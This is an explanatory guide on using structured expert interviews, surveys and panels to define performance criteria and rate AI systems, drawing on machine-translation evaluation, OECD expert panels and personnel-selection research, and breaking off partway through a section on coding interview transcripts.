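# Using structured expert interviews to set performance criteria and rate AI systems

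## What expert ratings measure and when they are needed

In expert rating, researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by asking people who know a field to judge the systems used in it. They ask a panel of these experts what good performance at a task consists of and how far particular systems, past and present, achieve it. If a later panel answers the same questions about newer systems, the difference between the two sets of answers is an estimate of progress. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for instance, has had panels rate AI on tests written for people. The main alternative is a direct test, such as a benchmark, in which researchers run the system on tasks and score the result.

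Similar methods already existed in personnel psychology and technology forecasting. Personnel psychologists have to rate employees whose output is often hard to count, so they developed procedures for defining good work before anyone rates it. Technology forecasters built indices of the "state of the art" from the properties of a machine that engineers thought important. In AI, the call for better measures came largely from people who wanted to forecast the field. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, found little formal analysis of what progress in AI consists of. He objected that benchmarks are static, since they leave out how the field reached its present level and how one benchmark relates to another. He also preferred the plural "states of the art", because the state of the art depends on the hardware, the data and the amount of human tuning. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues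 (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, then asked experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle first. The study used the Delphi method, a survey in rounds in which participants see a summary of one another's answers before they respond again. Fifteen of the 32 people invited took part, and twelve of them scored the proposed topics, placing the quality of performance metrics among the highest priorities.

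### Criteria, ratings and forecasts

An interviewer can ask an expert for criteria (what should count as good performance), a rating (how well a given system performs) or a forecast (what future systems will do). These are easy to confuse in conversation, but an expert who can supply one may not be able to supply the others. Machine translation is a good example because researchers there have tried several sets of criteria and several kinds of rater on the same texts.

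In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) mixed translations by leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, the annual machine translation competition, with human translations of the same news texts, without telling the raters which were which. Professional translators then marked the errors in each segment, usually a sentence, under headings such as accuracy, fluency and terminology. Each major error added 5 points to the segment's score, each minor error 1 point and each minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scored 25, the worst possible score, since raters marked at most five errors per segment. A segment with one major error, two minor ones and one minor punctuation error therefore scores 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1.

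Those weights are part of the criteria, and experts cannot settle them just by reading translations. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to distinguish between systems. The choice of weights can change the ranking considerably. Human-B, one of the two human translations from Chinese into English, had the most minor errors of all ten entries and would have come last if only minor errors had counted. With major errors included, it came second, behind the other human translation and well ahead of every machine.

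Raters can disagree even when they use the same written criterion. In WMT's own evaluation, which used crowd workers to rate translations into English, Human-B finished ninth out of nine. A system that finished second there fell to ninth of ten when professionals marked the errors. Both the criteria and the raters changed, so this comparison can't by itself show which made the difference. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals use the same scale, from 0 ("nonsense") to 6 ("perfect"). The crowd workers ranked Human-B seventh and the professionals ranked it second, so most of the disagreement remained.

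WMT's rating criteria have also changed. Its evaluators scored adequacy and fluency on a five-point scale in 2006, ranked translations against each other from 2008 to 2016, and then gave continuous scores. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators in the 2026 round marked stretches of text as minor or major errors without naming the type of error. They made 561,481 such marks across 48 systems. Results from different procedures therefore can't be subtracted from one another to measure progress.

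Even if a translator marks every error in a system's translations correctly, this doesn't show how good next year's systems will be. Their quality depends on computing power, algorithms, data and researchers' effort, none of which the translator sees. One could make a forecast by extending the trend in several years of ratings, but the forecast would then rest on the trend, and the translator's skill would affect only the past ratings. Brundage, reviewing earlier work on prediction, reports that forecasts from explicit models have generally done better in AI than forecasts from intuition.

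### Agreement, reliability and validity

A performance criterion is a stated aspect of a system's performance, together with a way to judge how well the system does on it. An example for translation is the number of major errors of meaning per segment, as marked by a professional translator against the source text. "Good style" is not a criterion because it doesn't include a way to judge it. A rating is an expert's judgement of how well a system meets a criterion, recorded on a fixed scale. Researchers collect ratings in a structured interview, in which they ask every expert the same questions in the same order, then record and score the answers by fixed rules.

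Agreement is how often experts give the same rating, either as a plain proportion or corrected for matches expected by chance. Reliability is broader and covers how consistent ratings are across experts or occasions, so a single expert can be unreliable by rating the same case differently at different times. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, then compared the formula with the clinician on new cases. The formula contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it was almost always more accurate because it applied the same weights every time and the clinician did not.

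Validity is how far a rating reflects the capability that the researchers want to measure. Agreement among experts does not guarantee it, and a panel that agrees less can be more accurate. Suppose a system can answer 12 of 20 test questions, and ten experts judge whether it can answer each one. If all ten have watched the same impressive demonstration and say yes every time, they agree perfectly but are wrong about eight questions. A second panel of ten splits seven to three on every question, and the majority is right all 20 times, even though only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of experts (53%) agree on any one question.

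Something close to the first panel seems to have occurred in translation. In 2018 a group of researchers claimed that their system had matched human translators from Chinese into English. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) points out that the claim relied on bilingual crowd workers and came without any figures on agreement. High agreement would not have helped much, because raters who all miss the same fault still agree. An earlier comparison covering 11 languages, which *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also discusses, found that crowd workers accept machine output more readily than professional translators do, probably because they miss subtle faults. Collecting more judgements does not solve this problem. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), the 2019 round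 of WMT gathered about 730,000 judgements, two thirds of them from crowd workers and the rest from researchers in the field, with no panel of translators. The professionals' ratings are preferable mainly because professionals can point to the wrong words, which a third person can then check, and less because they agree with one another.

Experts and panels also differ in severity, the tendency to rate everything lower than others do. The opposite tendency is leniency. *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* reports that experts systematically give more critical ratings than intermediates or novices. Differences in severity can hide progress. If systems improve by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but the second panel is 10 points more severe than the first, the ratings will show no improvement. The same study found that expertise improved judgements of strong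 competitors but worsened judgements of weak ones, apparently because experts get used to near-ideal performances and stop distinguishing well among those far below that level. If this also applies to AI, the best experts may be poor judges of how much one weak old system improved on another.

### The case for judgement

Running AI systems and counting their right answers is an alternative to expert ratings only where someone has built a test. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a public archive of results at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, distinguished between a problem, such as translation, a metric for it, and a measurement, which is one system's score on that metric. They expected some problems to start with no metric. On translation, they say that human judgement finally decides whether a translation is accurate, and that automatic scores are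 used because human evaluation is expensive and hard to replicate.

Where tests exist, they often measure less than their names suggest. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a chapter for the OECD, describes AI systems as brittle, meaning that they may solve one class of problem well and fail on problems that differ only subtly. For example, a speech recogniser may come within a few percentage points of human performance on a test and still be unable to understand speech in arbitrary settings. Cohn also recounts the history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made up of sentences in which a pronoun such as "they" could refer to either of two parties. Its designers intended the right choice to require common sense that no program could extract from word statistics. No system got past the preliminary round of a competition in 2016, but later language models reached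 about 90% on the standard set. Word statistics proved much more useful for the test than the designers had expected, so a high score no longer supported the conclusion that a system had common sense.

Tests also stop distinguishing between the best systems sooner than they used to. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score when the test launched in July 2025 was about 5%, on 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) explains that the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but errors on that scale could not explain the whole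 rise. The latest score leaves only about one problem unsolved, which is too few to rank future systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI on practical work, has met a similar limit. It measures ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

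A panel can rate a capability for which nobody has written a test, and it can identify what a saturated test left out. This advantage is limited because scores can also bunch near the top of a rating scale. Crowd workers using a scale from 0 to 6 rated all ten Chinese–English entries between 4.83 and 5.11, which barely separated them. When professionals marked errors instead, scores for the same entries ranged from 3.43 to 5.85 points per segment. The measure stayed useful because the raters had a finer criterion and were able to apply it, but few people can do this for mathematics at the level of Tier 4.

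### The case against

Experts may mostly repeat test results they already know. An AI researcher who says that a system reads at the level of a good student may be recalling a reading benchmark. The rating then has the benchmark's faults, plus any gaps or errors in the expert's memory, and it arrives later and costs more than the benchmark result.

It also isn't independent confirmation, although it looks like it. Suppose that a rating is the true capability plus an error that all the experts share, because they read the same leaderboard, plus an error specific to each expert. If the shared error has standard deviation s and the individual error e, the average of n ratings has a typical error of √(s² + e²/n). If both are 10 points, one expert is typically off by 14.1 points, ten experts by 10.5 and a hundred by just over 10. Adding experts reduces the effect of their individual errors but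 not of the shared one.

Human ratings can be worse than automatic scores if the wrong people give them. Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic metrics matched professionals' ranking of translations better than WMT's human scores did.

The objection seems right where a test is sound, current and close to the capability in question. A panel adds little in that case, and the OECD itself later turned towards direct tests. The objection is weaker for tasks that nobody has tested, where an expert has to reason from known results to an unknown one, using knowledge of how such systems tend to fail. Brittleness gives some reason to doubt that knowledge, because an AI system's success on one problem may not be decent evidence of success on a similar problem, as it is for a person.

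### When expert judgement deserves trust

Psychologists have studied this question for decades in other professions. Klein had studied fire commanders whose rapid decisions were often excellent, while Kahneman had run experiments in which intuition went wrong. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. They call this regularity the environment's "validity", which differs from the validity of a rating. A nurse on a neonatal ward can learn the early signs of infection because such signs exist and the infant soon recovers or gets worse. A trader has little chance of learning to predict which stock will rise, because the price already reflects any public information that would help.

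The results in different professions fit this fairly well. Researchers disagreed about whether experts perform well, and Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed the dispute to which experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had studied fields such as physics. He found competence among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well on tasks that recur often, provide feedback and involve things that stay the same. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. For example, an auditor may be very good with accounts receivable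 but much less good at spotting fraud.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, they cite the same research in support of the evaluation service of their company, Forum AI, and suggest that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and financial risk assessment may meet the conditions. Some may, but Shanteau lists intelligence analysts among the poor performers and physicians among both the good and the poor, so one has to look at the particular judgement rather than just the profession.

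Expert judgements of AI are most likely to be reliable when the expert has a piece of the system's output in front of them. A translator rating a machine translation, for example, has a fixed text to judge and can identify errors separately. Translators whose own drafts go to an editor have also had years of correction. Judgements are much less likely to be reliable when experts say from memory whether a system could do a task that nobody has run it on, because they seldom find out whether they were right and the system keeps changing. Someone whose impression of AI in mathematics dated from the launch of FrontierMath Tier 4 would have been wrong by nearly the whole length of the scale fourteen months later. Daily use of the current system on similar tasks would provide some of the missing practice, but even a distinguished AI researcher may have had none. Forecasts over many years are less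 reliable still. In Philip Tetlock's long study, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, political experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Stating criteria is partly a decision about what matters, so no later event will prove the criteria right. It is also a separate skill from rating, and a good rater may explain the standard behind the ratings poorly. For example, nurses on a neonatal ward could not at first explain how they recognised a sick infant, and researchers identified the signs only by questioning them about specific incidents.

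An expert's confidence does little to distinguish these cases. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but the feeling persisted. An interviewer will learn more by asking when the expert last used the system, on what tasks, and how they found out whether it had succeeded.

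## Choosing the experts and preparing the interview

Few people know both what good work in a field consists of and what AI systems can do there, so a panel usually needs more than one kind of expert. In translation, for example, professional translators and editors know what a good translation is. People who use translations can only partly judge them. An engineer working from a translated manual can tell whether the instructions make sense, but not whether they match the original. AI researchers know how developers build the systems, which tests they have passed and what tends to make them fail, but most have never translated for a living.

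Practitioners and users are the right people to ask for criteria, and practitioners should also rate output. AI researchers are most useful for judging whether a system could do a task nobody has run it on, provided they have used the system recently.

A good rating scale may reduce the need for experts. A review of job interviews by Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues cites a 2002 study in which job experts rated no better than untrained people when examples of behaviour defined the points on the scale. The translation results don't fit this finding, since crowd workers and professionals ranked the same texts very differently on one scale. Perhaps a scale can replace expertise only if non-experts can see what it describes.

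Some projects need both kinds of knowledge in one person. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, asked experts how much AI would help cyber attackers, which requires knowledge of AI and of cyber attacks. They say few people have both, and a single risk model takes these experts up to a month of part-time work. They also had a language model simulate five cybersecurity experts, and its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. This result is weak support for replacing human experts with a model, particularly on a panel that rates language models.

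AI researchers also specialise. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the OECD recruited and questioned its panels, suspect that specialists in language processing underrated AI on questions with pictures because they had not followed progress in computer vision. Giving each specialist only the questions in their own subfield did not work, because many questions required both language processing and computer vision. An organiser can instead list the subfields the test involves and recruit at least two people for each, so that no area depends on one person's knowledge. The OECD also wanted psychologists, who could explain what a test demands of a human.

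### Employers, secrecy and screening

People at AI companies often know the newest systems best, but they are hard to recruit. Baret and colleagues found that computer scientists in industry often felt uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy, and thought larger payments might be needed to attract them. An organiser can make participation easier by promising in the invitation to ask only about released systems and published results. The answer sheet should have a "cannot say" option separate from "don't know", so that experts who must keep information secret are not counted as lacking it. Experts should declare their employer and any financial stake when they join, and should not rate their own employer's products, because a conflict of interest can bias a rating.

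Some organisers of expert panels test members on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do better. Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that the procedure may alienate experts. A simpler version for AI is to run a system on ten tasks, half of which it fails, and ask each candidate which ones it completed. Someone guessing has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. But someone who is right 70% of the time on such questions has only a 38% chance, so a pass mark of eight would exclude most of these fairly good judges. With a pass mark of six, 85% of them would pass, but so would 38% of the guessers.

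Ten questions are too few to choose between candidates, but they work well as practice. The organiser can show the expert the correct answers afterwards and ask what misled them. Murray and colleagues similarly use simple calibration exercises to prepare domain experts who are not used to estimating probabilities.

### The OECD's recruitment experiment

In 2022 the OECD tried to find out how many experts it could recruit to rate AI on science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. It wanted a much larger group than its earlier panels, which had 11 and 15 experts (OECD, *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, 2023).

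The existing panel recommended 119 experts, and the project team found 51 more through research laboratories' web pages, lists of conference attendees and other organisations. These 170 people, 111 men and 59 women, came from 19 countries. The team also recruited 19 graduate students. In a short first e-mail, the team asked only whether the expert wanted to hear more, because people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The team then sent interested experts the details of the survey and of what they would get for completing it.

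| Group | Approached | Answered the first e-mail | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts recommended by the panel | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Experts found by the team | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Total | 189 | 63 | 33 |

Recruitment was harder than the total suggests. The 19 students responded to a form sent to university forums and the existing panel, and the number of people who saw it is unknown. Of the 170 experienced experts contacted, 44 replied (26%) and 18 completed the survey (11%). Nearly half of the final group were students, whom the OECD had offered EUR 250 each.

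Personal recommendations clearly helped Baret and colleagues find experts, but it is less clear that they made experts more willing to take part. Baret and colleagues stress the value of recommendations because 77% of the experts who replied had come through one. That figure mostly reflects who was on the list, since 70% of all listed experts had come through one too. The difference in response rates between recommended and other experts was not statistically significant.

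The team randomly divided the 44 experts who replied into four groups of 11. It offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, another both, and the last neither. The group offered both had the highest completion rate. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The completion rate was also low in the group offered nothing.

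Because the groups are so small, the comparison between money and co-authorship is weaker than it sounds. "More than half" of 11 is at least six people, and "fewer than one in five" is at most two. If the counts were six and two, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. Comparing all 22 experts who were offered money with the 22 who weren't gives a firmer result. The group offered both did best, so at least 13 of the experts offered money must have finished, which leaves at most five of the others. Chance would produce a gap of that size about 3% of the time.

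When asked afterwards about their motives, the respondents mostly chose interest in the assessment and its questions, and co-authorship came last. This is compatible with the experiment, because everyone who answered had completed the survey, and an interested expert may still need to be paid to find the time. Most of those who dropped out told the team they were withdrawing, typically for lack of time or interest.

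### Repeating the panel

The OECD wanted to update its measures regularly, perhaps every two to five years. Baret and colleagues concluded that this would be very difficult with a large group, if feasible at all. An organiser who wants 50 experienced experts and offers everyone EUR 800 would have to approach about 330 people and pay EUR 40,000 in honoraria, plus staff costs. This assumes that 26% reply and 59% of those finish, as in the OECD's paid groups at the lowest possible count. The next round would need either the same people or another long list from a limited pool.

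A shorter task would probably help more than a larger fee. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) asked 47 specialists to complete a brief web survey about their own subject, and 30 did so (64%). The OECD's survey was long and complex, though it also differed from this one in other ways. Giving each expert only some of the questions would shorten the task, but Baret and colleagues point out that filling the gaps reliably requires a large sample.

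A small standing panel is more realistic. The OECD's small and large groups gave similar overall results (a later section covers how many raters a stable average needs). But even a small panel took much more time and money than the OECD had expected, and members leave. If three in four return each time, a panel of 12 has nine of its original members in the second round and about seven in the third. The organiser should therefore ask members at the start to commit to at least two rounds, and replace them a few at a time so that some people rate in consecutive rounds.

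### What makes an interview structured

Most of the evidence on interviews comes from hiring, where an interviewer questions applicants and scores them. Levashina and colleagues work from a list of 15 components of structure that Campion, Palmer and Campion published in 1997. Seven concern the questions and eight the evaluation of the answers. The ones that matter most for interviewing experts about AI are these:

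- Every expert gets the same questions in the same order, since an early question can affect the answer to a later one.
- The interviewer uses only follow-up questions, called probes, that the organiser has written in advance.
- Each answer gets its own score under a written rule, instead of one overall impression at the end.
- Interviewers take separate notes and score the answers before they discuss them.

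In practice, interviews described as "structured" often use far fewer than the 15 components. Levashina and colleagues examined descriptions of 104 interviews in recent research and found an average of about six. Interviewers asked everyone the same questions in 74% of the interviews and rated each answer in 71%. Only 27% limited follow-up questions, 19% required detailed notes and 4% prohibited discussion between interviews. Some articles may have left out components that the interviewers did use, but several of the rarest would have taken almost no effort to include.

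Deciding how much to probe is the difficult part. If interviewers can't probe at all, a brief or shy expert gives answers that nobody can score, but if they can probe without limit, each expert in effect gets a different interview. Levashina and colleagues cite a 1969 experiment in which interviewers agreed more when they were not allowed to probe. They also describe a study in which probing increased faking, apparently because applicants took the follow-up question as a hint about what the interviewer wanted. They recommend planning neutral probes, using them the same way with everyone, and probing only when an answer is clearly incomplete or off the point, or when the person is shy. They admit that there is almost no research on how probing affects the results of structured interviews.

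### The evidence from job interviews

Personnel researchers measure an interview's validity by the correlation between interview scores and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores do not predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) compared 19 ways of choosing employees and estimated a validity of 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones.

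Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that such figures were too high because of a mistaken correction. When employers hire mainly the applicants who score well on a test, a study of those hires covers only part of the range of scores, which lowers the correlation between scores and job performance. Earlier researchers corrected for this using studies of applicants. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had usually chosen by some other method, and for them the correction should have been small. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores falls to 60% of its original size, and the correction raises the correlation by 67%. If the employer used a different method only moderately related to the test, the appropriate correction is generally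 below 10%.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares old and new validity estimates for interviews. The estimate for structured interviews fell from 0.51 to 0.42, and the estimate for unstructured ones fell from 0.38 to 0.19. These lower estimates weaken the case for interviews in general. But the case for structuring them is stronger, because the gap between the two types grew from 0.13 to 0.23 and structured interviews moved to the top of the ranking of selection methods.

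Validity varies a lot around these averages. For structured interviews, the standard deviation across settings is 0.19, and in about one setting in ten the validity is below 0.18, which is no better than the average unstructured interview. As interview researchers, Huffcutt and Murphy welcomed the new ranking in *Structured interviews*, but they urged readers to look beyond the average. Some specialists had doubted the advantage of structure altogether. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, questioned it using newer methods of meta-analysis, so part of the disagreement is probably about statistical corrections rather than what happens in interviews.

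Studies of reliability support the same conclusion and depend less on those corrections. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) combined 111 measurements of how consistently interviewers rated the same applicants. Scores that depend heavily on who did the interview can't predict anything else well, so low reliability limits validity. They estimated that validity could reach at most 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones. They also found that collecting several ratings helped when the researchers combined them by a formula, but found no evidence that it helped when interviewers combined them by judgement.

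Reliability also depends on whether the interviewers heard the same answers. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a more recent meta-analysis of 125 measurements, found an average reliability of 0.74 when interviewers sat on a panel together and 0.44 when they held separate interviews. The panel figure is higher partly because it excludes variation in an applicant's answers between interviews. A score's correlation with anything else can't normally exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so the limit on validity is 0.86 for panels and 0.66 for separate interviews.

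### What carries over to rating machines

The validity figures themselves don't carry over to expert interviews about AI. A job interviewer judges the person answering the questions, whereas an expert interviewed about AI judges a system that isn't present. A correlation of 0.42 with an applicant's later performance therefore doesn't show how accurately a translator rates a translation system.

The control of differences between interviewers does carry over, because these differences arise in much the same way whatever the topic. An interviewer who improvises will get different material from each expert, and one who hears a colleague's opinion first will score the answers differently. The result on combining ratings is also likely to hold, although it conflicts with common practice. *Structured Interviews*, from the US Office of Personnel Management, tells interviewers on a hiring panel to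 reach a consensus on each score. An organiser interviewing experts should instead keep the separate scores and average them by a rule fixed beforehand, since a consensus hides how far people disagreed. The reliability figures also suggest interviewing a few experts twice, with different interviewers, because two people who score the same recording may agree well even if a second interview with the same expert would have gone differently.

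Experts have less reason to fake answers than applicants who want a job, but they may still guess to avoid looking uninformed. Levashina and colleagues cite research on opinion polls in which pressing people who had said "don't know" to a factual question led to guesses and inflated answers. The same applies to an AI researcher who has never used the system in question, so the interviewer should record "don't know" and move on.

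The content of the questions may matter as much as the format. Sackett and colleagues note that the best predictors of job performance tend to be job-specific, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge, while general measures of ability and personality do worse. A commentary on their work, *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), distinguishes a method from the quality it measures. Even a perfectly standardised interview about how "intelligent" a translation system is would be a poor way to learn how well it translates.

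### Interview, survey or workshop

An organiser can question experts individually, in a group or in writing. The OECD used workshops and surveys, so the interview figures below are rough planning estimates.

| | Individual interview | Written survey | Group workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts reached | 10 to 20 | The most; 33 in the OECD's 2022 experiment | Few; 11 in the OECD's 2016 pilot |
| Time per expert | About an hour | Depends on the number of questions; experts choose when | Two days in the 2016 pilot |
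| Main cost | Staff time for interviewing and scoring | Finding experts and paying them | Travel, accommodation and a skilled facilitator |
| Depth | Reasons and examples; the interviewer can clear up a misunderstanding | Ratings and short comments | Reasons, and experts can show each other evidence |
| Main weakness | Experts can't learn from one another | Misunderstandings go unnoticed | Dominant members can sway the rest |

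Interviewing 12 experts for an hour each and spending three hours scoring each interview takes 48 hours of staff time and 12 hours of expert time. A two-day workshop for 11 people takes about 150 hours of expert time at seven hours a day. The OECD's first workshop was still worthwhile, because the experts had to agree on what they were rating before their ratings could mean much, but it left them little time to think alone about 113 test questions.

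In most later studies, the OECD had experts complete a survey on their own and then meet online for three hours to discuss the results. It invited them to revise their ratings, but none did, although several explained in the meeting how they would change them. The survey data therefore missed some of what they had learned. An organiser can avoid this by having everyone enter final ratings privately before the meeting ends.

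For a small project, it is probably best to interview practitioners first, use their answers to write the criteria, and then survey a wider group for the ratings. A meeting is worth holding when the experts disagree widely in the survey or when one of them may know of evidence that the others have missed.

### A model interview guide

The guide below is for professional translators who use AI in their work. The organiser needs saved translations of the same ten news passages by a current system and by one from 2020. The interview takes about an hour. AI researchers who don't translate need a version without questions 3 to 7, and the organiser should report their answers separately.

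| | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who employs you, and do you have a financial interest in any system on this list? | To identify systems that the expert should not rate |
| 2 | When did you last use an AI system for translation, on what texts, and how did you find out whether the result was right? | To establish how much practice and feedback lie behind the ratings |
| 3 | Think of the last translation that you had to correct heavily. What was wrong with it? | To get criteria from a real case instead of general ideals |
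| 4 | Which of those faults would make a translation unusable, and which would be quick to fix? | To learn how much weight each criterion should have |
| 5 | Here are two translations of one passage. Which is better, and which words show it? | To check that the expert can apply the criteria just stated |
| 6 | Here are ten passages with translations, set A. How would you rate each on this scale? | To rate the present system from its output, without revealing its name |
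| 7 | Here are the same passages with translations from set B. How would you rate each? | To rate the 2020 system under the same conditions |
| 8 | Could the best AI system you have used translate a court judgment to the same standard: yes, no or don't know? Which system is it? | To get a judgement on an untested task, and to keep it apart from the ratings of output |
| 9 | Is that answer based on your own use, on a published test or on what others have told you? | To separate first-hand knowledge from benchmark results the expert remembers |
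| 10 | Is there anything that makes a translation good or bad that we haven't asked about? | To catch missing criteria before the survey goes out |

Half of the experts should see the 2020 system's translations as set A, so that tiredness or practice doesn't always favour the same system. The wording and order of the questions stay the same. Only the organiser should know which system is which until the interviewers have recorded all the ratings.

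The interviewer needs only two probes for the open questions: "Can you give an example?" and "Can you show me where?" The first is for answers that lack an example, and the second is for answers that don't point to anything in the text. The interviewer uses each at most once per question. Praise and surprise also give the expert hints, so the interviewer should respond to every rating in the same way.

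The organiser should try the guide on two or three translators who won't be on the panel, and rewrite any question they understand differently. After that the wording stays fixed, even if someone thinks of a better version halfway through. Two people then independently score the open answers from the recordings, using a written list of the faults that count under each criterion.

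## Drawing performance criteria out of experts

The third question in the guide above asks translators about the last translation they had to correct heavily, rather than what makes a translation good. Most translators would probably answer the more general question with something like "accuracy and a natural style". That isn't yet a criterion, because a rater can't use it to decide whether a particular sentence is accurate enough.

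Experts give vague answers partly because, like the neonatal nurses, they use knowledge they have never put into words. General questions also tend to get general answers. In *The Critical Incident Technique*, Woolsey (1986) describes asking experts what close same-sex relationships are mainly for. They said "social support", which was too vague to study. She learned more by asking people to describe particular occasions when a friend did something that strengthened their bond.

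### The critical incident technique

The method Woolsey describes dates from the Second World War, when the psychologist John Flanagan wanted to know what effective pilots do. He asked combat veterans for incidents that had significantly helped or harmed their mission. To study disorientation in the air, he asked pilots to recall a time they had experienced it and describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. According to Woolsey, the resulting lists were more useful for selecting and training people than the vague descriptions used before. Flanagan published the full procedure in 1954 as *The critical incident technique*.

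An incident is something that really happened and that the speaker observed directly. It is critical if it had a marked effect on the outcome. The technique has five steps, which would look like this for machine translation of product manuals:

1. State the aim of the activity in everyday words, such as "a reader can use the product safely without seeing the original".
2. Decide who will report and what counts as an incident. The reporters could be translators who have corrected machine output in the past month, and an incident could be any fault that would have misled a reader.
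3. Collect the incidents, usually in recorded interviews. The interviewer asks what the text said, what it should have said and what happened as a result, then asks for a case where the system did unexpectedly well.
4. Sort the incidents into categories.
5. Report the categories at a level of detail that suits their use.

The first step can be hard. Woolsey mentions a study of grief in which experts disagreed about whether counsellors should aim for "recovery" or "progress". Small differences in wording also matter. In pilot interviews, she asked about "your best friend", which irritated some men who had no single best friend, so she changed the question to include close friends.

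Flanagan treated full and precise detail as a sign that a report was accurate, and vagueness as a warning. This is a weak check, because people can describe a false memory in detail. When the report is about AI, the interviewer can often check it against the text itself, which the translator may still have. Old incidents are also less of a problem when setting criteria than when rating systems. A mistranslated safety warning from 2022 is weak evidence about current systems, but it is still a good example of a serious fault.

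The technique's main weakness is that people remember dramatic failures. A system that makes every sentence slightly clumsy may never cause an incident, though correcting its work takes hours. An organiser should therefore show experts some ordinary output as well.

### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and how they reach a decision. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, did much to develop it. It overlaps with Flanagan's technique, and AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US health research agency, tells interviewers to use prepared probes to find out why people acted as they did. The two differ mostly in emphasis, since Flanagan wanted to know which actions affected the outcome and Klein looked for what the expert had seen that a beginner would have missed.

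In one version, the critical decision method, the interviewer and the expert go over a single incident several times. The expert first recounts it in full. The two of them then put the events in order and mark each point where the expert made a judgement. On the next pass, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed at each of those points, what it meant and what else the expert considered. On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions about how a judgement would have changed if some detail had been different.

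Suppose a legal translator is reading a machine translation of a contract and stops at "the supplier may deliver by 1 March". When the interviewer asks why, she says the original obliges the supplier to deliver, but the translation makes delivery optional. When asked what a beginner would have missed, she says the sentence reads well, so someone checking only the English would have passed it. When asked whether the error would matter in a news summary of the deal, she says it would hardly matter. The interviewer now has a criterion that the translation should preserve whether each clause creates a duty, a permission or a prohibition. A rater can check this by comparing the verbs that express these with the source. The interviewer also knows that the criterion applies to contracts but is much less important for news summaries.

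Experts may invent reasons after the fact, so the interviewer should test them. Here the interviewer need only change "may" to "must" in the same sentence and see whether the translator now accepts it. If she still dislikes the sentence, something else was bothering her.

### From transcripts to a list

Coding means attaching a short label to each transcript passage that describes a fault or a merit. At least two people should do this separately at first. Woolsey had three assistants extract the incidents from the same interview and compared their results with her own. She repeated this with further interviews until all three consistently found the same incidents and recorded the same amount of information about each.

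*More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how useful practitioners find AI benchmarks, for example, includes a codebook that lists each code with a short description and a count. The code for areas where existing benchmarks have problems has a count of 76, compared with 35 for areas that need more benchmarks and 14 for areas that have enough. The topics people talked about most may not be the most important, since one talkative person can raise a count considerably. A code as broad as "problems" also needs splitting before anyone can use it as a criterion.

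The next step is to merge codes that describe the same fault. The invented remarks below show the kinds of decision involved.

| Remark by a translator | Code | Criterion after merging |
|---|---|---|
| "The lease says the tenant must pay, and it put 'may'." | Duty turned into permission | Meaning: share of sentences that tell the reader to do the same thing as the source |
| "It dropped the 'not' from a warning." | Lost negation | Meaning, as above |
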